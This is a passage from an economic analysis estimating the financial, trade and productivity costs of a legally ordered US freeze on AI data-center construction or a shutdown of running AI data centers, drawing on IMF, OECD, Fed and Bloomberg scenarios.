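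The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years reached a record 1,268 basis points, or $12.68 a year for each $100 of debt. Traders commonly assume that lenders recover 40 percent of their money after a default, so an insurer would expect to pay out $60 of each $100. The price implies a default risk of about 12.68 ÷ 60, or 21 percent a year. The true risk is probably lower, since insurers charge extra for bearing it. But even without a national freeze, investors thought a major AI borrower might well default.

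### Why AI companies now borrow

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers out of operating cash flow, the money a business brings in after running costs but before investment. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the annual capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

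A company pays for a data center up front and earns the money back over years. If it builds one a year, it can pay for each new one with income from the earlier ones, but if it keeps doubling the number it builds, it spends more than it takes in, even when each data center is profitable. In December 2025, analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026, the Bank of England reports, analysts had raised that forecast to more than $1 trillion.

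In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, predicted that AI companies would have to turn from cash flow to debt (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). The companies have since borrowed heavily. The Federal Reserve's November financial stability report found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), such borrowing made up 31 percent of the bonds issued in 2026 by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

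Some companies have sold shares instead of borrowing. Alphabet raised almost $85 billion that way in the second quarter of 2026. Shareholders have no right to repayment on a fixed date, so a company that finances a data center with shares can survive a two-year delay more easily than one that borrowed.

### Leases and guarantees

Much of the financing does not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common arrangement in which investors set up a separate company to build and own a data center. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and agrees to rent the data center or buy its computing capacity for many years. The separate company then borrows against the promised payments, usually from a small group of private lenders.

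Meta used this kind of arrangement for its Richland Parish campus, called Hyperion. The project has roughly $27 billion of debt, according to the Columbia Business School article. Meta can leave when its first leases end after four years, but it may then have to compensate the owners if the campus has lost value.

The Fed found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. It also found more than $2 trillion of other commitments. Some are take-or-pay contracts, in which a company must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Others are guarantees to cover the difference if chips or buildings sell for less than an agreed price. These sums are not comparable with debt, because the payments stretch over many years and the companies may never have to pay out on some guarantees.

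A freeze would put the unstarted leases in doubt. Rent usually begins when the developer hands over a working building, which it could not do if the law stopped construction. Suppose a developer is building a $10 billion campus with $1 billion of its own money and $9 billion borrowed at 7 percent. A two-year delay near the end of construction would add $1.3 billion of interest, more than the developer's stake. The hyperscaler might owe nothing during that time, and some contracts might allow it to cancel, depending on what they say about changes in the law.

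Chipmakers sometimes promise to make up the difference if the chips that secure a loan lose too much value. These guarantees could fail in a freeze, because a chipmaker could lose most of its orders in the same months that lenders asked it to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a similar reliance on suppliers. Investors are willing to lend against long-term payments from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, partly because Broadcom and Google take on some of the risk.

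Some suppliers also buy shares in their customers, which spend the money on the suppliers' products. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this "circular" financing makes the real demand for AI hard to judge. In a freeze, the supplier would lose both a customer and an investment.

### How missed payments could affect other borrowers

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold much of the riskier debt, according to Lichtenberg. Private credit funds lend investors' money, rather than deposits, directly to companies. Pension funds and property funds also own stakes in data centers. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, utilities and the funds that lend to them.

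Most of that trillion is probably safe, since it includes lending to some of the world's strongest companies. American banks together earned about $268 billion in 2024, so they could absorb a 5 percent loss, or $50 billion, with less than three months' profit. A 20 percent loss, or $200 billion, would take about nine months' profit.

A bank that loses money often reduces its other lending. Suppose it has $10 of its own capital for every $100 of loans. If it loses $1 on a loan, it has $9 of capital and $99 of loans. To restore its old ratio without raising new capital, it has to cut its loans to $90. A $1 loss on a data-center loan can therefore mean $9 less lending to builders, shops and other borrowers outside AI.

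If investors in a private credit fund ask for their money back, the fund may not be able to sell its loans to half-built data centers, so it sells other assets instead. The prices of those assets fall, and other companies have to pay more to borrow. The Bank of England reported that some funds had already limited withdrawals by July.

Lenders also seize chips when borrowers default, and those chips may be worth little. Chips lose value faster than cars do, as Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, points out in an article on AI finance. If several large AI companies defaulted together, their lenders would all be trying to sell used chips at once. Under an investment freeze, chips that were already running might gain value because nobody could install new ones, while chips in storage would have few legal domestic buyers. Under an operating shutdown, lenders might have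 no buyers for any of the chips.

Uncertainty about who has lost money can do as much harm as the losses. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in a November speech that opaque financing can make sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides." A lender that cannot tell which insurers hold bad data-center loans may charge all of them more.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives a similar warning. It calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments now exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It also worries that investors who lose money on shares could be forced to sell government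 bonds. Such sales would push up borrowing costs during a freeze, when lower ones would be needed.

So far the damage has stayed within the AI sector. The Bank found that hedge funds had worsened some recent market swings by reducing their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited. This suggests that other markets can withstand a bad month for AI shares, but it is weaker evidence about a freeze, which would stop income from thousands of unfinished projects on the same day.

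A government that ordered a freeze could prepare for the strain on borrowers and lenders. In March 2020, as COVID-19 closed much of the economy, the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Companies' borrowing costs fell almost immediately, and the Fed eventually bought only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds. Congress also made it easier for banks to let borrowers postpone payments without recording the loans as troubled. A freeze law could similarly suspend loan payments on half-built data centers, but lenders would wait longer for their money, and taxpayers might have to cover some of the losses.

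### How much the largest companies could absorb

The usual reply to these worries is that the companies at the center of the buildout are among the richest in the world. The Bank of England's July report notes that most hyperscalers have low debt and credit ratings of AA− or better. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed describes the American banking system as sound and resilient.

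An investment freeze would leave these companies with more cash, at least at first. They would keep most of their operating cash flow, which is probably more than $600 billion a year, and could not spend it on data centers. The seven companies in the Fed's data have a little over $800 billion of ordinary debt, which they could in principle repay within about a year and a half. Their $1 trillion of future leases would cost only about $70 billion a year if the leases ran for 15 years.

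This is a strong argument that an investment freeze would not bankrupt Microsoft or Alphabet, but the companies at risk of running out of cash are mostly smaller ones. CoreWeave and the developers of half-built campuses have large debts and few other sources of income, and Alphabet has no duty to rescue their lenders unless it has guaranteed the loans. Some hyperscalers might buy unfinished sites cheaply, which would save the buildings but still leave the original lenders with a loss. Oracle is also in a weaker position than the other four. An investment freeze would therefore probably cause a series of failures among smaller companies, with losses for their lenders. Whether the damage spread further would depend on how much those lenders had themselves borrowed, and Furman thinks they have borrowed far less than the firms that failed in 2008.

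The reply is much weaker for an operating shutdown. The hyperscalers would still owe interest, and probably rent, on buildings they were not allowed to use. If the order covered only AI, their advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud businesses could still cover these payments. Buterin's pause button would also stop those businesses wherever their hardware carried its trusted chip, cutting off much of the cash that makes these companies look safe.

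## Effects on chip-exporting countries and the world economy

If a broad investment freeze stopped the $840 billion a year that companies spend on American data centers and their equipment, American GDP would at first fall by about $210 billion, because Furman's import share implies that the other $630 billion goes on imports. Those imports are also output, mostly of other countries, so world output would at first fall by the full $840 billion. That is about 0.7 percent of a world economy of roughly $123 trillion, before interest rates, share prices or other buyers react.

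### Where the money for a server goes

AI servers bought by American companies usually contain processors that Nvidia designed in California. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, makes the processors in Taiwan, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory in South Korea. A Taiwanese manufacturer such as Foxconn or Quanta then assembles the servers, often at a plant in Mexico. If the servers are shipped to the United States from Mexico, American trade statistics record their whole price as a Mexican import.

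The table divides a $100 million order among the places that earn the money, then applies the same shares to all $630 billion of imports. The division is illustrative, but Taiwan and South Korea's 62 percent of the foreign part matches their share of net trade in AI computing hardware, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as quoted in IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026).

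| Who earns the money | Part of a $100 million order | Yearly loss in a broad freeze | Loss as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip designers | $35 million | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Taiwan | $25 million | $160 billion | 16% |
| South Korea | $15 million | $95 billion | 5% |
| Mexico | $5 million | $30 billion | 2% |
| Other countries | $20 million | $125 billion | 0.2% |

On these assumptions, Americans and foreigners would each lose a little over $400 billion. The American loss is the $210 billion of lost domestic business plus the chip designers' lost earnings. The foreign loss would do far more damage because so much of it would fall on two fairly small economies.

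The losses in the table are upper estimates for a freeze in the United States alone, because some companies would build data centers in Canada or Malaysia instead and order the same servers. Memory makers could also sell more to phone and car companies, though at lower prices.

### How much the exporters depend on AI

Taiwan exported about $640 billion of goods in 2025. Almost $200 billion of that went to the United States, equal to more than a fifth of Taiwan's GDP. Nearly three-quarters of all its exports were computers, communications equipment, chips and other electronic parts. Not all of these were for AI, and their value includes imported components, so Taiwan earned less from AI than the total value of these exports.

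South Korea has a larger and more varied economy. Its chip exports were about $173 billion in 2025, or 9 percent of GDP, but they have grown a lot since. Its total exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Exports in September 2025 were $66 billion, so this implies about $120 billion in September 2026.

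The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026, after 8.8 percent in 2025, which would make it a fifth larger than in 2024. It expects South Korea's growth to rise from 1.1 percent to 3.3 percent. Since April, the IMF has raised its 2026 forecast by 5.5 percentage points for Taiwan and 1.4 points for South Korea, as Dow Jones' *Asia's Uneven Economic Resilience Faces Stress Tests, IMF Says* (2026) reports. Both countries import nearly all their fuel, which a war in the Middle East has made more expensive, so AI demand must have added more to the forecasts than these revisions show.

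Other suppliers also depend on AI orders, but less. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, lists Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand alongside South Korea among the hardware suppliers whose forecasts the IMF has raised. Mexico's server exports overstate its dependence, because its factories mostly assemble parts made in other countries.

**Prices and volumes.** Net trade in AI hardware has risen sharply as a share of world GDP, but IANS quotes the IMF as attributing the change to "price effects rather than volumes". If a freeze lowered chip prices, real GDP forecasts would therefore understate what exporting countries lost. Suppose a South Korean company sells a million memory chips at $100 each, and a freeze cuts the price to $60 without changing the number sold. Real GDP is unchanged because the company makes as many chips as before, but its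 income falls by $40 million, and workers' bonuses, dividends and corporate taxes fall with it.

The technology bust of 2001 suggests how badly a fall in orders can hurt these economies. Taiwan's exports fell by about 17 percent, and its economy went from growing by more than 6 percent to shrinking by more than 1 percent, its first annual contraction in decades. South Korea's chip exports fell by almost half, but its economy still grew by nearly 5 percent because consumers and builders kept spending. South Korea now has less growth outside exports to offset such a fall. The export boom has masked weak consumption and other weak sources of growth across Asia, according to 凤凰网's summary.

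### Scenarios from the IMF, the OECD and Bloomberg

In its October forecasts, the IMF already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). IANS reports that the IMF expects Taiwan's growth to fall to 4.3 percent in 2027, less than half the 2026 rate. World growth would be 3.4 percent in 2027. A bust or a freeze would reduce growth from these forecast rates, not from the rates of the present boom.

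IMF staff also considered three ways the boom might develop. In the best case, companies use AI widely, productivity rises and inflation stays under control. In another, AI works as promised but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates then rise for a while and growth slows, but the productivity gains still arrive later.

The third case is a bust, in which AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than expected, and investors lose confidence. American investment and Asian exports fall, share prices crash and the dollar weakens. The IMF adds that an out-of-control AI system or a devastating cyberattack using AI could also destroy confidence. It does not present the bust as a forecast or say how likely it is.

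The published summary puts the damage at up to 1.3 percentage points of world growth in 2028. That figure could refer to growth in 2028 or to the level of GDP, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) charts for these scenarios. If it refers to the level, the loss would be up to 1.3 percent of world GDP, or about $1.6 trillion at the economy's present size. If it refers to growth, any output lost in 2027 would add to the loss. In the worst case, therefore, the world economy would be at least 1.3 percent smaller in 2028 than it would otherwise have been.

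That is much worse than a scenario IMF staff had prepared a year earlier, in October 2025, in which a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter credit would take roughly 0.4 percentage points off world growth in the first year. Companies have since invested and borrowed far more, so the potential losses are larger. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, warns in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that in a severe correction "the losses could spread around the world," because investors worldwide hold American AI shares and bonds. A pension fund in Norway or Japan can lose money on a half-built data center in Texas even if its own country exports no chips.

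The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a bleak scenario of its own in December. In it, world growth would be 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026). Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) gives the OECD's main forecast as 3.3 percent in both years, so growth would fall to 2.6 percent and then 2.7 percent. By the end of 2028, the world economy would be about 1¼ percent smaller than in the main forecast.

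Part of that loss comes from lasting high energy prices, which the scenario combines with a fall in world share prices and a rise in risk premiums, the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets. A freeze would not raise energy prices, and might lower some of them by reducing demand for electricity. The published totals do not separate the two shocks, but 0.7 points is too high for the AI sell-off alone. However, the scenario does not include a ban on building, so the figure also leaves out any losses from one.

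Bloomberg has published the simulation closest to a freeze. Its analyst Ana Galvao described it in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. In the simulation, American shares fall by 20 percent, uncertainty jumps, risky borrowers pay more for credit, and data-center investment temporarily stalls. World GDP is 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and American growth almost stops. The loss would be larger if banks got into trouble.

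The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent in 2027, so "almost stops" suggests a loss of about two percentage points, or $700 billion. The remaining $900 billion, more than half of the total, would fall on other countries. Furman's bust costs the United States a quarter as much in its first year, but his model omits the credit strain and sudden uncertainty that Bloomberg adds.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Effect on the world economy |
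|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | About −0.4 points of growth in the first year |
| IMF bust, October 2026, in 凤凰网 | Lost faith in AI profits, less investment, share-price crash | GDP at least 1.3% lower in 2028 in the worst case |
| OECD, December 2026, in The News International | High energy prices and an AI-driven sell-off | −0.7 points of growth in 2027, −0.6 in 2028 |
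| Bloomberg, December 2026, in 冯 | Shares fall 20%, credit tightens, data-center investment stalls | GDP 1.3% lower in the first year |

### How an ordered freeze would differ

All these scenarios begin with investors changing their minds, whereas in a freeze a government would stop investment that companies still wanted to make. Choi Ji-young, an IMF official, thinks the boom will last for years because data-center projects take a long time and have only just begun. He says in IANS's *AI boom sustains S. Korea's growth despite global headwinds* (2026) that they are "unlikely to falter in a couple of years". That is a reason to doubt an early bust, but South Korea would still be exposed to a freeze imposed by law.

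Continuing demand would help exporters after the freeze ended. Suppose a memory factory costs $20 billion to build and $3 billion a year to keep idle, with its staff and machines ready. An owner who expects orders to return after two years will pay $6 billion to keep the factory ready, while one who thinks AI has failed will dismiss the engineers and sell the machines. An end date that chipmakers believed could therefore preserve much of the industry. If the freeze might last indefinitely, as under the Senate bill, chipmakers would have to plan more as if they faced a bust.

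Even a short freeze would lead chipmakers to postpone new factories, which take two years or more to build. When the freeze ended, companies would all want chips at once and there would be too few. That would resemble the IMF's shortage scenario, with rising prices and high profits for surviving exporters. Importers of electronics would pay more, as they have during the boom.

The first months of a freeze could be worse for exporters than a bust. In a bust, companies would still need servers for the buildings they had already started, but a law like the Senate bill would stop even those deliveries. Taiwanese factories would be left with finished servers that their American customers could not install, and those servers would lose value as newer designs appeared.

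The bill's ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar laws would add to the damage. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, so it would lose orders when Nvidia lost foreign customers. The United States and China together accounted for more than three-quarters of net imports of AI hardware in 2025, according to IMF figures quoted by IANS. If both countries joined a freeze, exporters would have few large buyers left.

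A freeze would lower interest rates, which would help countries outside the chip trade, and a weaker dollar would make dollar debts easier to repay. But investors who lose money on AI often sell other risky assets, including poor countries' bonds, so those countries' borrowing costs could rise before they fell.

The world economy would have little to cushion the shock in 2027. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that 32 economies now account for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April, and that the strongest performers have close links to AI hardware. The IMF assumes that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, will not reopen until March. The OECD warns that households have run down their savings and that support programs have strained public finances. A freeze early in the year could therefore coincide with the high energy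 prices in the OECD's scenario, although the freeze would not have caused the losses from those prices.

Bloomberg's estimate of a 1.3 percent loss of world GDP is probably the best available guide to the first year of a broad American freeze. The freeze would directly stop activity worth 0.7 percent of world GDP, so the estimate leaves room for further losses from falling share prices and tighter credit. A believable end date and new data centers abroad would reduce the loss, while the export ban or a banking crisis would increase it.

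An operating shutdown would also harm countries that neither make chips nor own AI shares. A company in Kenya or Portugal that uses an AI service running in Virginia would lose it on the same day as an American company. None of the IMF, OECD or Bloomberg scenarios includes a shutdown of data centers that are already running, so their estimates leave out this cost.

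## Lost AI services and postponed productivity gains

If the United States switched off its AI data centers today for two years, the loss of AI services would probably cost roughly 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP a year on average, and several times as much in the first few months. This would come on top of the 1.2 to 1.4 percent estimated for a broad investment freeze. A later shutdown would cost more, because companies hand more work to AI every year.

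Either kind of freeze would also postpone productivity gains from AI. Economists' estimates of those gains vary so widely that a two-year delay might cost anywhere from 0.1 to 15 percent of GDP.

### What runs in AI data centers

If AI data centers stopped only training and research, customers would not notice at once. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went to serving customers. The share spent on serving customers has probably risen as sales have grown, but a ban on training alone could still idle a lot of hardware without removing any existing service.

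Many owners of AI chips also run ordinary cloud services, such as web hosting, databases and file storage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65 percent of the world's cloud market, and none of them publishes how much of its revenue comes from AI. Carpinelli and colleagues think ordinary services probably still bring in most of the revenue.

AI hardware is easier to separate from other computing than AI revenue is. Ordinary programs run mainly on general-purpose processors, while AI runs on clusters of specialized chips that need more power per rack and stronger cooling. An operator could therefore switch off the AI racks in a building and leave the others running. But if a shutdown law used the Senate bill's definition of an AI data center, it would close some large sites that do no AI work.

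Shutting down data centers would be expensive. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centers in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and games around the world for much of a day. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) counts about 2,800 American data centers of all kinds, which use 5 to 6 percent of the country's electricity. Muller's figures imply that the data-processing and hosting industry produces about $500 billion a year, or 1.5 percent of GDP.

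### What a 90 or 99 percent cut would leave

American AI computing capacity more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025, according to research by the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that the newsletter Import AI summarizes. If world capacity has grown at about that pace, Buterin's 90 percent cut would undo about two years of growth. A 99 percent cut would undo about four years of growth, returning capacity to roughly its level when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

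The chips still running would do far more than the same number once did, because software has improved. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew almost 24-fold in 2025. If capacity tripled, better software accounts for the remaining eightfold gain. A government that left a tenth of large data centers running and auctioned their capacity could therefore preserve many of the most valuable services.

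Under Buterin's all-or-nothing scheme, the remaining tenth of computing power would be much less useful, because it would consist of consumer devices and perhaps older industrial machines without the trusted chip. Consumer devices can run small models, but these cannot replace the large models that now write software for companies.

If only the United States shut down its data centers, foreign ones would keep running. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that roughly half of the world's data-center capacity is in the United States. American customers could compete for the other half at higher prices, unless the law forbade it.

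### What customers pay

Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). The company multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, so one good month raises the figure quickly. Its actual revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

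OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Together, the two companies now sell AI services at a rate of about $131 billion a year.

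*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August, when Anthropic and OpenAI had $105 billion between them. If the rest of the market has kept pace with them, the total is now about $250 billion. This is approximate, partly because Anthropic records the full price when a customer buys through a cloud platform, while OpenAI records only its own share.

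GDP counts value added, which is a company's revenue minus what it buys from other companies. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, so its own value added was at most $7.1 billion, or 42 percent of its revenue. Most of the rest is value added by Amazon, Google and the other companies that rent computing power to Anthropic. If a fifth of the $250 billion pays for imported inputs and data centers abroad, the United States produces about $200 billion of AI services a year, or 0.6 percent of GDP.

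A shutdown would free few of the resources behind those services. Electricity and some staff could go to other uses, but the chips would sit idle and many bills would still be due. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure.

A freeze would avoid some damage from air pollution and carbon emissions. Muller estimates that generating electricity for American data centers does about $25 billion of damage a year, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. AI causes only part of that damage. He calculates that if AI raises GDP by 0.5 percent, the pollution it causes offsets 2.4 percent of the gain.

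In *Where is AI in GDP statistics*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that American "AI GDP" was about $250 billion in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic ended that year with combined annualized revenue of $30 billion. The estimate is much larger because it starts from spending on compute, whatever companies use the compute for. It is a reasonable measure of the activity a shutdown would stop. But companies use much of that compute to prepare future products, and the loss of those products is better counted among the postponed gains.

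### What users would pay beyond the price

Suppose three people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot, but would pay up to $100, $40 and $20. GDP includes the $60 they spend. If the chatbot disappears, they lose a service they value at $160. The $100 difference is consumer surplus, the value users get beyond the price. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that GDP leaves this surplus out because it counts goods and services at market prices.

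Falling prices have increased users' surplus. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), reports that the price of using certain advanced models has fallen by more than 99 percent. A task worth $10 to a user might once have cost $5 and now cost less than five cents. The user's surplus would have almost doubled, while the AI company's revenue from the task would have fallen to almost nothing.

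The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans received about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. They asked users how much money they would want to give it up for a month, and the average was $98. Those figures imply about 82 million users. If that number has since doubled and each person values AI as much as before, the surplus is now nearly $200 billion a year, about equal to the value of the AI services the United States produces.

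The estimate may be too high. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a student might mind losing an AI tutor less if every other student lost one too. The estimate also covers only consumers. Companies' gains from AI show up in profits, wages or lower prices, so they have to be estimated differently.

### Hulten's theorem and its limits

In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten proved a simple rule for how trouble in one industry affects the whole economy. For a small shock,

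change in GDP (%) ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × change in the industry's productivity (%)

The rule works because companies keep buying an input until the last dollar they spend on it brings in only about a dollar. If they lose a little of the input, they give up its least valuable uses, which are worth about what they cost.

Suppose American customers buy about $170 billion of AI services a year, which is two-thirds of the world total and 0.5 percent of GDP. Losing a tenth of those services would reduce GDP by about 0.05 percent. If the same proportion held for large shocks, losing 90 percent would reduce GDP by only 0.45 percent.

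Hulten's theorem does not hold for large shocks if the input is hard to replace. For example, people can cope with losing a tenth of their water by not washing the car, but losing 99 percent would leave them without enough to drink. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) extended the theorem to cover such shocks, which almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

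How fast the damage grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This measures how easily companies can use other things, such as workers or ordinary software, in place of AI. A common formula is

output = [(1 − s) + s × x^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where s is AI's normal share of spending, x is the fraction of AI services that remains, and output is 1 when nothing is missing. If σ is 0.5, AI is hard to replace, and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.995 + 0.005 ÷ x). With a tenth of AI left, output is 1 ÷ 1.045, or 4.3 percent below normal. If σ is 2, AI is easy to replace and the loss is much smaller.

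| AI services lost | Hulten's rule | Easy to replace (σ = 2) | Hard to replace (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% of GDP | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 0.45% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 33% |

How easily users can replace AI hardly affects the loss from a 10 percent cut in AI services, but the loss from a 90 percent cut is six times as large when AI is hard to replace as when it is easy. When AI is hard to replace, users bid up the price of the remaining services so much that AI's share of all spending rises from 0.5 percent to almost 5 percent, and each further unit lost does more harm than the one before.

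The 33 percent figure is not a believable forecast. In 2022 the American economy had almost no generative AI and still produced about nine-tenths of what it does now. Companies could go back to their old methods, at least while people remember them, but the formula assumes that AI stays just as hard to replace no matter how little of it is left.

Ordinary cloud computing is harder to replace than AI, because few banks or hospitals could return to paper records. If data-center services account for 1.5 percent of spending and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, losing 90 percent of all data-center services would reduce output by about 12 percent. The cost of a shutdown could therefore depend more on whether it spared ordinary cloud services than on what it did to AI.

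### The German gas test

Economists could check this kind of calculation in 2022, when Russia cut off most of Germany's gas. A group of economists had predicted a loss of between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP, while the chief executive of the chemical company BASF had asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann 2023), written by three members of that group, found that households and companies adapted and the economy did not collapse.

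They concluded that a whole economy can replace an input more easily than a single company can. A German factory that makes ammonia from gas may have no substitute for the gas, but farmers and other manufacturers can import ammonia. In an AI shutdown, a translation company that relies entirely on AI might fail, but its customers could hire human translators.

Prices helped a great deal. Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) recounts that the economists had advised the government to let gas prices rise so that people would save gas wherever it was easiest. Hassan's *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023) stresses that such forecasts assume a government preserves these incentives, and that there are plenty of examples of bad policy. An order that shut every large data center would prevent users from bidding for the capacity most important to them.

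Germany also had months of warning, gas in storage and other countries to buy from. Companies cannot store AI services, although they could use the time before a planned shutdown to finish software projects or train staff. A worldwide shutdown would leave them no other supplier. The German experience is therefore too optimistic a guide to the first months of an AI shutdown, but better evidence about the second year, when companies would have had time to adapt.

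### How hard AI is to replace today

Surveys show AI spreading quickly through American companies. Soto and colleagues report that adoption keeps rising, especially among large companies, but that use remains shallow even where many companies have adopted it. In one study they cite, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 percent of the companies used AI, but more than 80 percent said it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years.

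Experiments show much larger effects on particular tasks. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them solve 15 percent more problems per hour. Zheyuan Kevin Cui and colleagues found that software developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks.

In the customer-support study, people who had been using the AI assistant still worked faster during its outages than they had before they first got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. A shutdown would therefore not take away every gain at once. But the outages were short and the assistant only suggested replies, so the study is weaker evidence about long shutdowns and about companies whose AI does whole jobs.

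AI's productivity gains on individual tasks have not yet produced a clear gain for the whole economy. Soto and colleagues compared industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but this gap has stayed fairly steady over time. A programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for someone else to test it, and new technologies often take years to raise measured productivity.

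If AI had already made the economy 4 percent more productive, the gain would probably show up in these comparisons. This suggests that companies could eventually replace most of what AI does for them at a modest cost, which is closer to the easy case in the table. The hard case is more plausible in the first few months, before companies have hired people and reorganized their work.

Suppose a 90 percent cut reduces output by 4.3 percent for three months and by 0.7 percent for the remaining 21 months. The total loss would be 2.3 percent of a year's GDP, or about $770 billion over two years. Lost sales to foreign customers might add as much as 0.2 percent of GDP a year. The average loss would then be about 1.3 percent of GDP, or $450 billion, a year.

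The same shutdown will cost more in later years because spending on AI services is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic tripled their combined revenue in 2024 and more than quadrupled it in 2025, according to You and Bye. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year in September, up from about 950 a year earlier. If American spending on AI services doubled to 1 percent of GDP, a 90 percent cut would reduce output by 1.4 percent in the easy case and 8.3 percent in the hard one. If spending reached 2 percent of GDP, the losses would be 2.7 and 15 percent.

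Revenue may not keep doubling every year. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter, and OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in October and November. But AI could become harder to replace even if spending on it grew slowly. Soto and colleagues mention early evidence that companies respond to AI by hiring fewer young workers rather than laying people off. A law firm that stops training junior lawyers because AI drafts its contracts will have fewer people each year who could do that work if the AI became unavailable.

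### What a delay costs

Suppose AI would add g percentage points to economic growth each year, and a freeze delays all of this by T years. After the freeze, the economy always has the AI gains that it would otherwise have had T years earlier, so

GDP is lower by about g × T percent

If AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, a two-year delay would make GDP 1 percent lower, or about $340 billion a year at its present size. If AI would add five points, the same delay would make GDP about 10 percent lower. Because growth compounds, a more exact formula for the loss is 1 − (1 + g)^−T, where g is the added annual growth as a fraction and T is the delay in years. This gives 9.3 percent in the second case. The gap grows gradually until the freeze ends.

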